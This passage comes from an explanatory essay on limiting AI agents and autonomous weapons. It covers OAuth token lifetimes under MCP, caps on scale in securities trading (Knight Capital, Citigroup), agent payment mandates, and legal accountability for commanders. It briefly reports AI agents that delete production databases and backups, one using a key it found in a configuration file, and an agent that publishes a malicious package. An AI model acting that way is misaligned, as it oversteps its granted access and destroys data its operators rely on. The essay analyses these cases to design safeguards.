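The Model Context Protocol (MCP) includes OAuth. Anthropic, which created MCP, describes it in *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) as the industry standard for connecting agents to applications. Under the July 2026 version, set out in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a service that checks tokens must reject any token that has expired or that the authorization server issued for a different service.

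But the protocol makes authorization optional. Agents that connect to a program on the same computer usually take their credentials from the computer's settings, and MCP's rules on expired tokens don't cover those credentials. Even where the rules apply, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short token lifetimes but doesn't require them.

### A one-hour token stolen at minute five

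Suppose the firm gives the agent that merges its customer records a one-hour access token at 10:00. At 10:05 an attacker copies the token from a log file. The database accepts the attacker's requests because they carry a valid token. How long the attacker's access lasts depends on what else was in the log and on what the firm does.

| Case | Access ends | Attacker's time |
|---|---|---|
| Access token stolen, nobody notices | 11:00 | 55 minutes |
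| Firm revokes the token at 10:15; database checks each token with the authorization server | 10:15 | 10 minutes |
| Firm revokes the token at 10:15; database checks tokens by itself | 11:00 | 55 minutes |
| Refresh token stolen too; attacker renews at 10:50, agent tries to renew at 11:00 | 11:50 | 105 minutes |
| Refresh token stolen too; the agent has finished and never renews | When somebody notices | No fixed limit |

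The second and third cases differ because of how the service checks tokens. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes two designs. In one, the token is only a reference, so the service must check it with the authorization server each time. Revoking that token stops it almost at once, apart from any delay while the change spreads between servers. In the other, the token is self-contained, so the service can check it without contacting the authorization server. This is faster, but the service can't detect that the firm has revoked the token unless the firm builds an extra connection between the two systems.

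The fourth case relies on rotation, which MCP requires for software that can't keep its own credentials secret, such as an app on a user's computer. Each refresh token works once, and using it produces a new one. When the agent presents its old refresh token at 11:00, the server detects that somebody has already used it. IETF's *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* explains that the server can't tell the attacker from the legitimate agent, so it revokes the current refresh token and the real user has to approve access again. The database in this example checks access tokens without contacting the server, so the attacker's last one works until 11:50.

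Rotation detects a theft only if both the agent and the attacker try to renew. If the agent finished its work at 10:40 and never renews again, the attacker can keep renewing without raising an alarm.

A firm can prevent some of these thefts by tying the token to a cryptographic key on the agent's machine, so that a copy won't work elsewhere. This doesn't help if the attacker takes over the agent's software, which has the key. It also doesn't help if a planted instruction leads the agent to misuse its token at 10:05. The agent then passes every check, and only the token's scope, a monitor or a person can stop it before 11:00.

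Expiry also does not undo what an agent did while its token was valid. It does not delete copies of records, and if the agent used its hour to create a second account, that account may still provide access after the first token expires. The account would then remain a danger after the deadline, as a mine does when it fails to self-destruct.

### When nobody is there to revoke

Suppose that a token lasts L minutes and someone misuses it t minutes after the start. People take D minutes to notice and revoke it, and the revocation takes another s minutes to reach the service. If nobody can renew the token, the misuse can last for:

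min(L − t, D + s)

With L = 60, t = 5, D = 10 and s = 0, the misuse lasts 10 minutes. If nobody is watching, D has no limit and the misuse lasts 55 minutes. Revocation is usually better when a supervisor is present, because the supervisor can respond to what is happening. Expiry works without a supervisor, but it also cuts off an agent that is doing nothing wrong. IDPro, a professional body, similarly considers it necessary for organisations that can't revoke tokens in real time to choose a token lifetime.

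A user who leaves an agent running overnight most needs short-lived tokens, because nobody will notice a problem until morning, but also has the strongest reason to want long-lived ones, because the task will stop if access expires before it finishes. Even in scientific computing, where institutions routinely share access, AARC's *Recommendations for token lifetimes* notes that users, operators and security experts disagree about the best lifetimes.

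Software can do some of the supervisor's work. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), a proposed standard, would let a security tool send an authorization server a request to revoke all of a user's tokens at once and make the user log in again. The tool would still have to detect the problem, and the request may have no immediate effect on self-contained tokens.

Official guidance for agents is at an early stage. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It asked how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys, and whether an agent's identity should last only as long as its task. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026),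 the outline of a talk scheduled for November on NIST's next steps. Other systems have similar problems. Biometric Update's *NIST warns token security remains a critical weakness in cloud, federal systems* reports that NIST, in an earlier draft, called weak protection and revocation of tokens a continuing serious risk.

### Renewal without a human decision

A credential's short lifetime limits how long an agent can work only if someone has to decide whether to renew it. The software company Arcade says an access token might last 15 minutes. Once a user has approved access, an agent with a refresh token would renew such a token 31 times over an eight-hour night without asking anyone again.

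MCP's developers have made this kind of renewal easier. Dawson (2026) observed in *OIDC-Flavored Refresh Token Guidance* that major programs, including Claude and the coding tool Cursor, weren't explicitly requesting refresh tokens. Inconsistent practice could force users to log in repeatedly, so the guidance explains how a program can request a refresh token. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, says that traditional OAuth was often designed for short interactions, whereas agents' tasks can run for long periods and need more privileges along the way. Under MCP, an agent that asks for a new permission should also request its earlier ones again, so its access may grow during the task.

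Short tokens are still useful when they renew automatically. If the firm cancels the agent's access, the server will refuse the next renewal, so even a self-contained token stops working within 15 minutes. This helps a supervisor who is slow to act, but not a firm that has no supervisor, because the server will keep renewing the token until someone cancels the agent's access.

The IETF recommends that refresh tokens expire after a period without use. That protects against a forgotten app, but not against a runaway agent, which keeps using its token. With 15-minute tokens, the two agents that spent eleven days asking each other for clarification would each have renewed their access more than a thousand times.

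The Hague rule for floating mines suggests a better time limit, one that starts when a person's control ends. A firm could let an agent renew its tokens for four hours after a responsible person last reviewed the task, and then refuse further renewals. The authorization server would enforce the deadline even if the agent was still working. But the reviewer has to actually examine the work. Users of Claude Code approve nearly all of its permission prompts, and people would probably approve a prompt that appeared every 15 minutes asking whether to continue just as readily. A single review after four hours, with a list of what the agent has changed, seems more likely to get someone's attention.

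### More work in the same hour

A fixed time limit also allows more actions as agents get faster. Suppose an agent makes 10 tool calls a minute. If someone misuses its one-hour token from minute five, the remaining 55 minutes allow 550 calls. An agent ten times faster could make 5,500 in the same period. To hold the total number of calls per token steady, the firm would have to cut the token's life from 60 minutes to six. Running ten copies of the old agent on the same token would increase the number of calls just as much.

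People don't react any faster when the agents they supervise speed up. If the firm needs ten minutes to notice a problem, the old agent makes 100 calls in that time and the new one makes 1,000. For mines, a 15-day setting allows about as much harm now as it did in 1991, because the danger depends on who walks or drives past.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures AI progress with a "time horizon", which can be confused with how long a model runs. METR estimates the horizon from how long tasks take skilled people. A model with an eight-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that would take a skilled person eight hours, but it might finish them in 20 minutes. In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

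A firm therefore can't use the horizon to decide how long a token should last, but the horizon does show that agents can complete longer tasks on their own. If an agent takes 20 minutes to finish a task that takes a person eight hours, a one-hour token covers three such tasks, or 24 hours of human work. A manager who thinks of an hour's access as an hour of an employee's work would badly underestimate what the agent could do.

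### Limits by work done

The firm could limit the work instead of the time, by tying the credential to its cap of 200 merges. A faster agent would reach the limit sooner but couldn't go beyond it, and neither could an attacker who stole the credential. For a more serious action, such as a large payment, the firm could issue a credential that works once and only for that payment.

Enforcing a limit on the number of actions takes more than checking the time. A self-contained token can't keep a count, because using it doesn't change it or its copies. The service has to keep the count, and if the agent works through several servers, they must share one total. Otherwise an agent limited to 200 merges could make 200 on each of five servers, or 1,000 in all. The firm also has to choose the right unit to count, since one command may change a single record or a whole table.

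A limit on work also doesn't account for changing circumstances. An agent that has used 50 of its 200 merges could make the other 150 a month later, when the firm may have changed its rules about which records are duplicates. The firm therefore has reason to limit both work and time, and to end the agent's access when it reaches either limit, as Ye and Tan's contracts do. As agents get faster, they will usually reach the work limit first, and the time limit will mainly matter for permission that nobody has used or reviewed for a while.

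## Whether caps on scale contain the damage

A cap on scale limits how many acts a system may carry out, how fast, or how much they may be worth. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, a treaty of 2008, contains a cap of this kind. It bans bombs, shells and rockets that release small explosives, called submunitions, over an area. In the treaty text published by the Parliament of Australia, the ban covers submunitions that weigh less than 20 kilograms each, but exempts a weapon that meets all these conditions:

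- It contains fewer than ten submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Its designers made each submunition to detect and engage a single target object.
- Each submunition has electronic features that destroy and deactivate it.

An exempt submunition that finds its own target is an autonomous weapon, and the ICRC lists sensor-fused munitions among the autonomous weapons already in use. The states that joined the treaty have therefore accepted some autonomous weapons, partly because each shell releases only a few.

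But the cap applies to each munition, not each attack, so an army that fires 100 exempt shells could release 900 submunitions. The cap also does little without the other conditions, since nine bomblets that explode wherever they land could hit nine houses.

### Why a cap doesn't depend on the cause

If a system may carry out at most N acts, and no single act can do more than h of harm, then the total harm can't exceed N × h, whatever goes wrong. This is true of a software bug, a typing mistake or a hacker's attack, so whoever sets the limit doesn't need to predict which will happen. The strike cap in the earlier exposure model worked for the same reason.

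A cap on the rate gives people time to react. If the system may carry out R acts a minute and people need T minutes to stop it, the harm can't exceed R × T × h. With both caps, the limit is:

min(N, R × T) × h

Suppose a shop allows its AI agent to issue up to five refunds a minute, each worth up to $100. If the staff take 20 minutes to notice a fault, the shop could lose $10,000. A total cap of 50 refunds limits the loss to $5,000, even if nobody notices the fault.

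### Controls on securities orders

Securities trading is the best-documented test of such caps, because firms have long automated their orders and regulators publish detailed accounts of failures. The main tool is the pre-trade risk control, an automatic check that blocks orders above a set price, size or exposure before they reach the market.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010 for brokers with direct access to a market. Under *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), their controls must reject orders that would take a customer's total, or the broker's own, over a credit or capital threshold. The controls must also reject apparent duplicates and orders of an abnormal price or size. The broker must directly control these financial checks and can't leave them to a customer, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

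The rule contains no dollar amounts. SEC staff explain in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that a broker chooses its own thresholds but should be ready to show how each one meaningfully limits its exposure.

The EU's technical standard for algorithmic trading, RTS 6 (*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, 2017), lists more kinds of control. The settings below are invented for a small trading firm.

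| Control | What it stops | Example setting |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | An order far from the market price | 5% from the last price |
| Maximum order size | One huge order | $500,000 |
| Message limit | A flood of orders, changes and cancellations | 50 a second |
| Execution throttle | A strategy that keeps repeating itself | 1,000 runs, then off until a named person restarts it |
| Exposure threshold | Many ordinary orders that add up | $10 million in total |
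| Kill switch | Orders still waiting in the market | Cancels all of them at once |

Suppose a faulty program buys $400,000 of shares every second at a fair price. Its orders pass the price collar, the size limit and the message limit. The exposure threshold stops it after 25 seconds, long before the throttle would. The kill switch could stop it sooner if somebody noticed, but it can't reverse completed purchases.

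As well as these caps, RTS 6 requires firms to monitor their algorithms in real time, with alerts that appear within five seconds. A firm may send an order that its controls have blocked only in exceptional circumstances, and only for that trade. Its risk managers must check the order and a designated person must authorise it.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. Its automated router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the router's servers still held Power Peg, code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had once counted the shares traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg,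 which would no longer stop once an order was filled.

In late July 2012 Knight was installing new code on its eight servers, but a technician missed one. The new code reused a signal that had once switched on Power Peg. On 1 August, 212 customer orders carrying that signal reached the eighth server. It kept sending smaller orders after it had filled the originals, and sent millions in about 45 minutes. Knight made more than four million trades in 154 stocks and lost over $460 million.

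A limit on the size of each order would have done very little, because the average trade was about 100 shares. Knight had a price control that stopped orders more than 9.5% away from the best price in the market, but it didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, including these 212.

Knight's most useful cap was a $2 million position limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could stop orders. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion more than it had sold in some stocks, and sold about $3.15 billion more than it had bought in others. If these positions grew at a steady rate, they passed the limit in less than a second.

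An enforced limit that low might have kept interrupting normal business. But even a $100 million limit would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds, with a loss of about $7 million if the ratio of loss to positions had been the same.

Knight relied instead on people watching a screen that showed positions but not the limits, and that fell behind when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, a Knight system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error, but nobody had set these up as alerts or acted on them. As losses mounted, Knight tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which caused those servers to run Power Peg too. A cap would have stopped the orders without anyone having to diagnose the fault.

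Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote prices in the real market and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system to prevent a repeat, but didn't ask whether the firm could stop bad orders from other systems. The SEC criticised it for fixing only the exact problem that had occurred. A firm-wide cap would have covered both failures, although they had nothing in common technically.

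Rule 15c3-5 was in force by then, and Knight's own review had concluded that the firm complied with it. The review had checked that existing controls worked, but not what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. (Knight later settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.)

The damage also went beyond Knight's own loss. In 37 stocks the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading, so some other investors bought or sold at worse prices. A cap on a firm's own exposure reduces harm to others only indirectly.

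### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Knight had almost no working cap at the point where its orders left the firm. Citigroup's London trading company had several, and they stopped most of a much larger mistake.

A trader who wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for their value, which created a basket worth $444 billion. According to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader didn't notice because a price feed was down and the software used a price of minus one. The box the trader checked therefore showed minus 58 million, which looked right.

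Citigroup's order system had hard blocks, which traders couldn't override, and soft blocks, which they could. The basket set off 711 warnings in one window that showed only 18 at a time. The Prudential Regulation Authority, another UK regulator, reports in its *Final Notice* (2024) that 65 of the 711 were hard blocks. The trader overrode all the soft blocks without scrolling down. A final window then showed the correct value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

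| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as the trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Refused by the trading system (missing data or closed markets) | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after selling had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Actually sold, across nearly all the orders | – | $1.4 billion |

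The FCA concluded that either of two missing hard blocks would have stopped everything. One was a cap on the value of a whole basket. The equivalent desk in New York had had such a cap since 2013, and it was set at $4 billion by 2022. The other block compared each order with the number of shares normally traded in a day. Citigroup applied it to orders sent straight to an exchange, but not to orders sent through its trading algorithms.

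Other controls were set too high. The hard block on each order was $2 billion, roughly 12,000 times the average order in the intended basket, which was about $166,000. Another control suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far. Citigroup had raised that threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and didn't review it until after the incident. The control suspended only eight orders, and would have suspended more at 5%.

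Citigroup afterwards cut the cap on each order to $250 million and added a $4 billion cap on each basket. The basket cap matters more, because 349 orders just under $250 million each would add up to about $87 billion. But it still allows large mistakes. If a desk wanted to sell $58 million and entered a basket 50 times too large, the basket would be worth $2.9 billion, twice what Citigroup sold by mistake. That is under the cap, although other controls might catch it.

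The remaining protection came from the algorithm the trader had chosen, which spreads sales over the day. It wasn't meant as a safeguard, but it worked as a rate limit, so Citigroup sold only about $100 million a minute. At 09:07, about ten minutes after selling began, the trader noticed a strange figure on a risk report, and after several attempts cancelled the orders at 09:10. Citigroup lost $48 million. A leading index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales.

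One of the two teams assigned to watch for such problems passed on none of the 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The other team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and its email about the incident came 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled. The case supports combining caps with supervision, but it also suggests that supervisors need a system slow enough to let them intervene and one clear number more than they need a long list of warnings.

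Knight and Citigroup are only two cases, and regulators wrote about them because the controls had failed. They are good evidence about which caps a firm needs, but not about how often caps block legitimate orders or stop mistakes that nobody hears about.

### When a cap causes a loss

Stopping a system halfway through a job can also do harm. In May 2018 the same Citigroup company had to buy and sell 3.5 million shares at the same closing price to move a client's holding from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its limit of €20 million. Citigroup's staff at first saw only the rejected purchase, so they split it into two smaller orders and got one into the closing auction with no limit on the price. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that buying 2 million shares without the matching sale pushed the price up, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

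Splitting the order was normal, but it shows how easily people or software can stay within a cap on single acts without reducing the total. The loss occurred because the cap affected two orders that only made sense together. Similarly, an AI agent moving records could reach its limit after deleting the old copies but before saving the new ones. Engineers can avoid this by making the database treat linked steps as one transaction, which it either completes or cancels as a whole.

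### Budgets and payment mandates for AI agents

Engineers use some of the same caps for AI agents. A rate limit caps the number of requests an agent may send per minute. A token budget caps the amount of text its model may process, and therefore its cost. The two agents that spent eleven days asking each other for clarification used about $3 a minute on average. A rate limit might have allowed that, because the pace was modest. A $20 budget would have stopped them after about seven minutes.

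When an agent pays for something, the seller also needs proof that the customer authorised the payment. Google announced a standard for this, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025, and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops standards for logging in. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, for no more than $1,000.

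The agent first restates the user's request as it has understood it. The user confirms this on a screen that no AI model controls, for instance with a fingerprint, which signs an "open mandate" containing the conditions. Besides a budget, these can include permitted payees, a range of dates and rules on repeat purchases, according to the payments firm Eco. When the agent finds two tickets for $960, it signs a "closed mandate" for that purchase. The ticket seller checks the tickets against the user's conditions, and the company that supplies the payment details checks the price. Tickets for $1,100 would fail the price check.

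AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary deterministic code to make these checks, so an agent can't persuade another AI model to let a payment through. This enforces the budget, but the agent could still buy bad seats for $960, since the mandate only covers the conditions the user thought to include.

The agent might also use one open mandate at two ticket sites. Each seller would see a valid purchase of $960, and the user would pay $1,920. AP2 forbids an agent to present an open mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected. But this rule relies on the agent to obey it, and the specification treats the agent as a potential attacker. To make the rule reliable, someone else has to count how often the mandate is used, and the company that supplies the payment details is best placed to do so.

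A simpler method is to give the agent a limited amount of money. VentureBeat reports that the start-up Skyfire lets users put funds into an account for an agent and set a spending limit. If the account holds $1,000 and can't be overdrawn, the agent can't spend more than that, however many shops it visits.

OpenAI relies on per-action approval for now. On 13 November 2026 it launched a wallet for Dots, its personal agents, in partnership with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. According to *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026), the agents never receive the card details and every purchase requires a security check. The user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*).

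People may take more care when approving a purchase with their own money than when approving the hundredth command in a coding session. But OpenAI expects to let users delegate more over time, and they will depend more on caps as they approve purchases less often.

### A thousand agents with $100 each

Suppose a company runs 1,000 purchasing agents and lets each one spend $100. Every agent obeys its cap, but together they can spend $100,000. If the cap is $100 a day and nobody notices a problem for 30 days, they can spend $3 million.

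How likely this is depends on whether the agents fail independently. Suppose each has a 1% chance of wasting its whole $100. If the failures are independent, about ten agents will fail and the company will lose about $1,000, almost certainly less than $2,500. But the agents probably run on the same model with the same instructions, so one misleading web page or one faulty update could affect them all. If they either all fail or all work, the average loss is still $1,000, but the company has a 1% chance of losing the full $100,000.

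The company therefore also needs a cap on the total. If the agents normally spend $2,000 a day between them, it might set a shared daily limit of $5,000. It should keep the $100 caps too, because otherwise one faulty agent could use up the whole budget and leave the other 999 with nothing.

A shared spending limit works only if the software reserves money as soon as an agent asks for it. Otherwise, if $100 of the budget is left and 50 agents check the balance at the same moment, each can go on to make a $100 purchase, and together they overspend by $4,900. RTS 6 similarly requires trading firms to count an order towards their limits as soon as they send it. Knight's position limits for its trading groups didn't count orders that exchanges hadn't yet filled.

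The same problem arises when the agents use several payment services, each with its own limit. The SEC's staff say that brokers with separate control systems for different markets have to coordinate them. Such coordination may get harder as AI agents start to hand tasks to one another. If an agent with a $100 mandate could pass it to ten others, somebody would have to ensure that they shared $100 rather than getting $100 each. The current version of AP2 doesn't cover such delegation.

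No company can cap what other companies' agents do. If agents from 500 firms all react to the same false news by selling the same share, each firm may be well within its limits while the price collapses. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers for this, which pause trading in a share when its price moves too fast. A shop, bank or payment network could similarly limit the total it accepts from all agents in an hour, though this would also turn away honest customers.

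Armed forces have the same difficulty with strikes. A cap of two strikes per commander allows 200 if 100 commanders each reach it on the same day, and their munitions may all use a type of sensor that mistakes one kind of civilian vehicle for a radar. A limit on scale therefore has to apply at a level of command where someone can count all the strikes.

### Harm from a single act

All of these caps depend on a limit to how much harm one act can do. If a single act can cause a disaster, reducing the number of acts from a thousand to one still leaves that possibility.

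In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives, although he had told it not to change anything. A limit of a few commands an hour would not have prevented this, because a single command can delete a database. Lemkin restored the data, and Replit's chief executive said the company would separate the databases its agents use for development from customers' live ones, which limits what the agents can reach rather than how much they can do.

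Harm can also spread after the act is over. When Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package during a misconfigured security test, 15 outside systems installed it from a single upload, and a cap on uploads would have counted only that upload.

Secrets are the hardest thing to protect with a cap on scale. A company can prevent an agent from copying a million customer records by limiting how much data it sends out. But a password may be only 20 characters long, so any limit that lets the agent send an ordinary email also lets it send the password. If the secret is a patient's diagnosis, the company also can't replace it after a leak, as it could a password.

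Whoever sets the limits can sometimes make a single act less harmful, so that capping the number of acts becomes useful again. With a recent backup, deleting a database loses only a few hours' work. A 24-hour delay before any deletion takes effect gives someone the chance to cancel it. Where neither is possible, only a cap of zero protects anything. The company can remove the agent's access to the secret or the dangerous command, or require a person to approve each use.

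Few of these remedies are available for weapons. Deaths cannot be reversed the way lost data can be restored from a backup, and a munition that waited a day before exploding would be useless against a moving target. A commander can still reduce the harm from one strike by choosing a smaller warhead or an area without civilians.

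## Whether setting the limits makes a person accountable

A system may kill a civilian or empty a customer's account even under tight limits, and somebody may then have to answer for it. The obvious candidate is the person who set the limits, since they decided what the system could do. The ICRC holds that commanders remain accountable for their legal judgements about an attack, although its October 2025 paper leaves aside the difficulty of holding them to account.

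When people say that whoever set the limits is accountable, they may mean that investigators can identify that person, that the person deserves blame, or that victims can get compensation. Any of these can be true without the others. A signed form may identify an officer who did nothing wrong. A shop can repay a customer without finding out which employee set up its AI agent, and a court can convict a commander who has no money for the victims' families.

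### Inside or outside the limits, foreseeable or not

The table gives an example of each kind of harm the commander's two loitering munitions might do, who would probably be held responsible for it, and the legal position of a firm whose AI agent does comparable harm. Courts have decided few such cases, so these are estimates from general legal principles.

| | The limit-setter could have foreseen it | The limit-setter could not have foreseen it |
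|---|---|---|
| Inside the limits | A strike on a radar kills patients in a clinic beside it, which is marked on the map. The commander may face discipline or prosecution. A firm would probably be liable for negligence. | A strike on a radar kills a family sheltering unseen in a shed. Probably nobody is criminally liable, and governments disagree about the state's responsibility. A firm might still owe money under a contract or consumer law. |
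| Outside the limits | Jamming drives a munition out of its box, as the manual warned. The commander may answer for launching it anyway. A firm would probably be liable for failing to enforce its limit. | A hidden software fault sends a munition out of its box. The commander is not criminally liable. A firm may not have been negligent, but the software's maker may be liable for the defect. |

It isn't always clear whether an act was within the limits. *Nine Seconds*, an article by the law firm Wilk Auslander, describes an AI agent that met a routine obstacle on 24 April 2026. The agent found an access key in a configuration file, used it to reach a cloud platform, and deleted a company's production database and all the backups. The company presumably never meant to give the agent that power, but the key worked, so no enforced limit stopped it. If the company argued that the agent had exceeded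 its limits, it would also be admitting that it hadn't enforced them.

### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

The International Criminal Court can convict a commander only if the commander had the required state of mind. Article 30 of the *Rome Statute*, the treaty that set up the court, requires "intent and knowledge" unless another provision sets a different standard. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

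A commander who sends munitions to attack a village meets this test, and so does one who is practically certain that an attack will kill civilians. A commander who knows only that civilians might die is harder to convict. In the earlier exposure model, a two-hour flight had a 26% chance of at least one wrongful strike. A commander who knew that figure would know of a serious risk, but not that a wrongful strike would occur.

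If the commander launched 20 such flights, the chance of at least one wrongful strike would be 1 − 0.74²⁰, or 99.8%. The commander could then be almost certain that the campaign would include a wrongful strike, but not that any particular flight would. A prosecutor who charged each attack separately would have trouble using that near-certainty.

In law, recklessness means foreseeing a risk and taking it without justification. Many European legal systems have a similar concept, *dolus eventualis*, which means foreseeing a harmful result and accepting it. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, report that many scholars think Article 30 of the Rome Statute generally excludes recklessness. Scholars disagree about whether the statute's separate crime of "intentionally" attacking civilians covers *dolus eventualis*.

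Additional Protocol I instead makes it a crime to attack civilians "wilfully". The ICRC's commentary and the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia interpret this word to include recklessness, so a reckless commander might be guilty under the protocol but not under the Rome Statute. *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes* (2021) points out that the argument for including recklessness typically relies on the decisions of international tribunals, while states have the main responsibility for trying such crimes. A national court might not follow those decisions.

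Neither treaty makes ordinary negligence a war crime. But according to the ICRC commentary, quoted in Rebecca Crootof's *War Torts* (2016), failing to seek precise information deserves at least disciplinary punishment. A commander who didn't notice the clinic because they never looked at the map might therefore lose their post without being guilty of a war crime.

These rules can reward ignorance. A commander who asks how often the sensor makes mistakes gains knowledge that a prosecutor could use, while one who doesn't ask may only have been negligent. Armed forces could reduce this incentive by requiring commanders to consider specific risks before each launch and sign a record that they did.

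### Superiors, supervisors and states

A superior can be guilty without ordering a crime. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is responsible if they knew or should have known that their forces were committing crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a much lower standard than intent. Bo and colleagues cite an argument that a commander could be negligent if they knew about a software update that would make a weapon more accurate and didn't install it.

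Command responsibility normally requires a subordinate who has committed a crime. A munition can't have a guilty mind, and if the person who launched it did nothing criminal, there may be no crime for the superior to answer for. Some scholars would treat the weapon itself as a subordinate. That conflicts with a principle states agreed on in the UN talks, that they cannot transfer accountability to machines.

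The doctrine works better when a person has misused the weapon. Suppose a lieutenant repeatedly draws boxes over a village to kill the people living there, and a colonel receives the plans but ignores them. The lieutenant has committed a crime, and the plans help prove that the colonel should have known about it.

Live supervision doesn't necessarily make convictions easier. If a supervisor sees a bus approach the target and fails to press the stop button, it is unclear whether that omission is a war crime. The negotiators of the Rome Statute couldn't agree on a general rule about omissions, so they left it out. The person who set the weapon's limits took an action, so in some cases they may be easier to prosecute than the supervisor.

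Setting the limits may seem remote from the killing. Gaeta's *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* examines theories that treat the strike as the weapon's own act. The ICRC's view that an attack begins when a person activates the weapon avoids this difficulty, because activation is plainly a human act. Tsilonis would add an article to the Rome Statute on crimes committed with autonomous weapons.

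A state answers for the conduct of its armed forces, so it can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. But the state must still have broken a rule. The proportionality rule in international humanitarian law (IHL) concerns the harm an attacker should expect, so an attack that causes an unexpected death doesn't necessarily break it. The United States told the UN expert group that unintended harm from an accident or malfunction "is not a violation of IHL as such". Switzerland maintained that states remain responsible for unlawful harm from their autonomous weapons, including harm caused by a malfunction.

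The two statements only partly conflict, since Switzerland was discussing unlawful acts and the United States was denying that every accident is unlawful. They still imply different results if a hidden fault sends a munition into a town. Bo and colleagues ask states to work out which failures are accidents and which are breaches. Some experts would judge this by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available.

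Crootof proposes that states should be liable for serious violations of the laws of war involving autonomous weapons, even if nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. She calls these violations "war torts", after the branch of civil law that makes people pay for harm they cause. Compensation would then depend less on a criminal conviction. The proposal would also give armed forces a financial reason to choose tighter limits, though states with large armed forces would have an equally clear reason to reject it.

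### What a recorded envelope can prove

A written record of the limits makes it easier to prove what the person who set them knew. Suppose the planning software logs that the commander opened a map showing a clinic at 09:40, extended the permitted area to include it at 09:50, and launched at 09:55. A prosecutor could show that the commander had the relevant information and then made the attack more dangerous. If the permitted area had excluded the clinic and the munition had flown there anyway, the same record would give investigators reason to look at the people who built or maintained the weapon.

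The record is more useful when read with the weapon's manual. States that conduct legal reviews of new weapons can put their conclusions in manuals on when soldiers may use each weapon. If a manual forbids use near airports and the commander sets the weapon's permitted area around one, Bo and colleagues consider that possible evidence of intent or knowledge. They add that users may assume that developers and testers did their work in good faith, so a useful record must also name whoever supplied the error rates and target profiles the commander relied on.

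The record can't show what the commander believed. The map may have been open while the commander was reading something else. Armed forces also control their own logs, and outside investigators usually depend on the state's willingness to share them, unless the UN Security Council has issued a binding decision. The United Kingdom told the UN group that automated recording might improve accountability, but it would do so for outsiders only if they could see the recordings.

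In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a civil case, Singapore's Court of Appeal examined the state of mind of the person who had set a program's limits. A programmer at the trading firm B2C2 had written fallback prices into its software for when market data was missing. After a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange, the software sold at about 250 times the market rate, and Quoine cancelled the trades. The judges had to decide whether B2C2 had knowingly taken advantage of someone's mistake. The majority looked mainly at what the programmer knew and intended when he wrote the program. They found that he hadn't been trying to exploit such a mistake, and Quoine lost.

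A good record may also show that the person who set the limits did nothing wrong. Suppose the commander checked recent images, excluded every known building from the box, allowed only ten minutes, and still killed the family in the shed. The commander neither intended their deaths nor took an unreasonable risk, and no subordinate committed a crime. The weapon's developers could be guilty of aiding a crime only if someone had committed one. So probably nobody is criminally liable, just as an artillery crew might not be if it had shelled the same radar with the same care.

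### The responsibility gap

Philosophers disagree about whether this result is a special problem for autonomous weapons. Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that a just war requires someone who can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. He argued that when a weapon makes its own choices, this can't be its programmers, who can't predict those choices, or its commander, who can't control them. Nor can it be the machine, because it can't suffer and so can't be punished. He concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, and compared them to child soldiers, who act on their own but aren't fully responsible for what they do.

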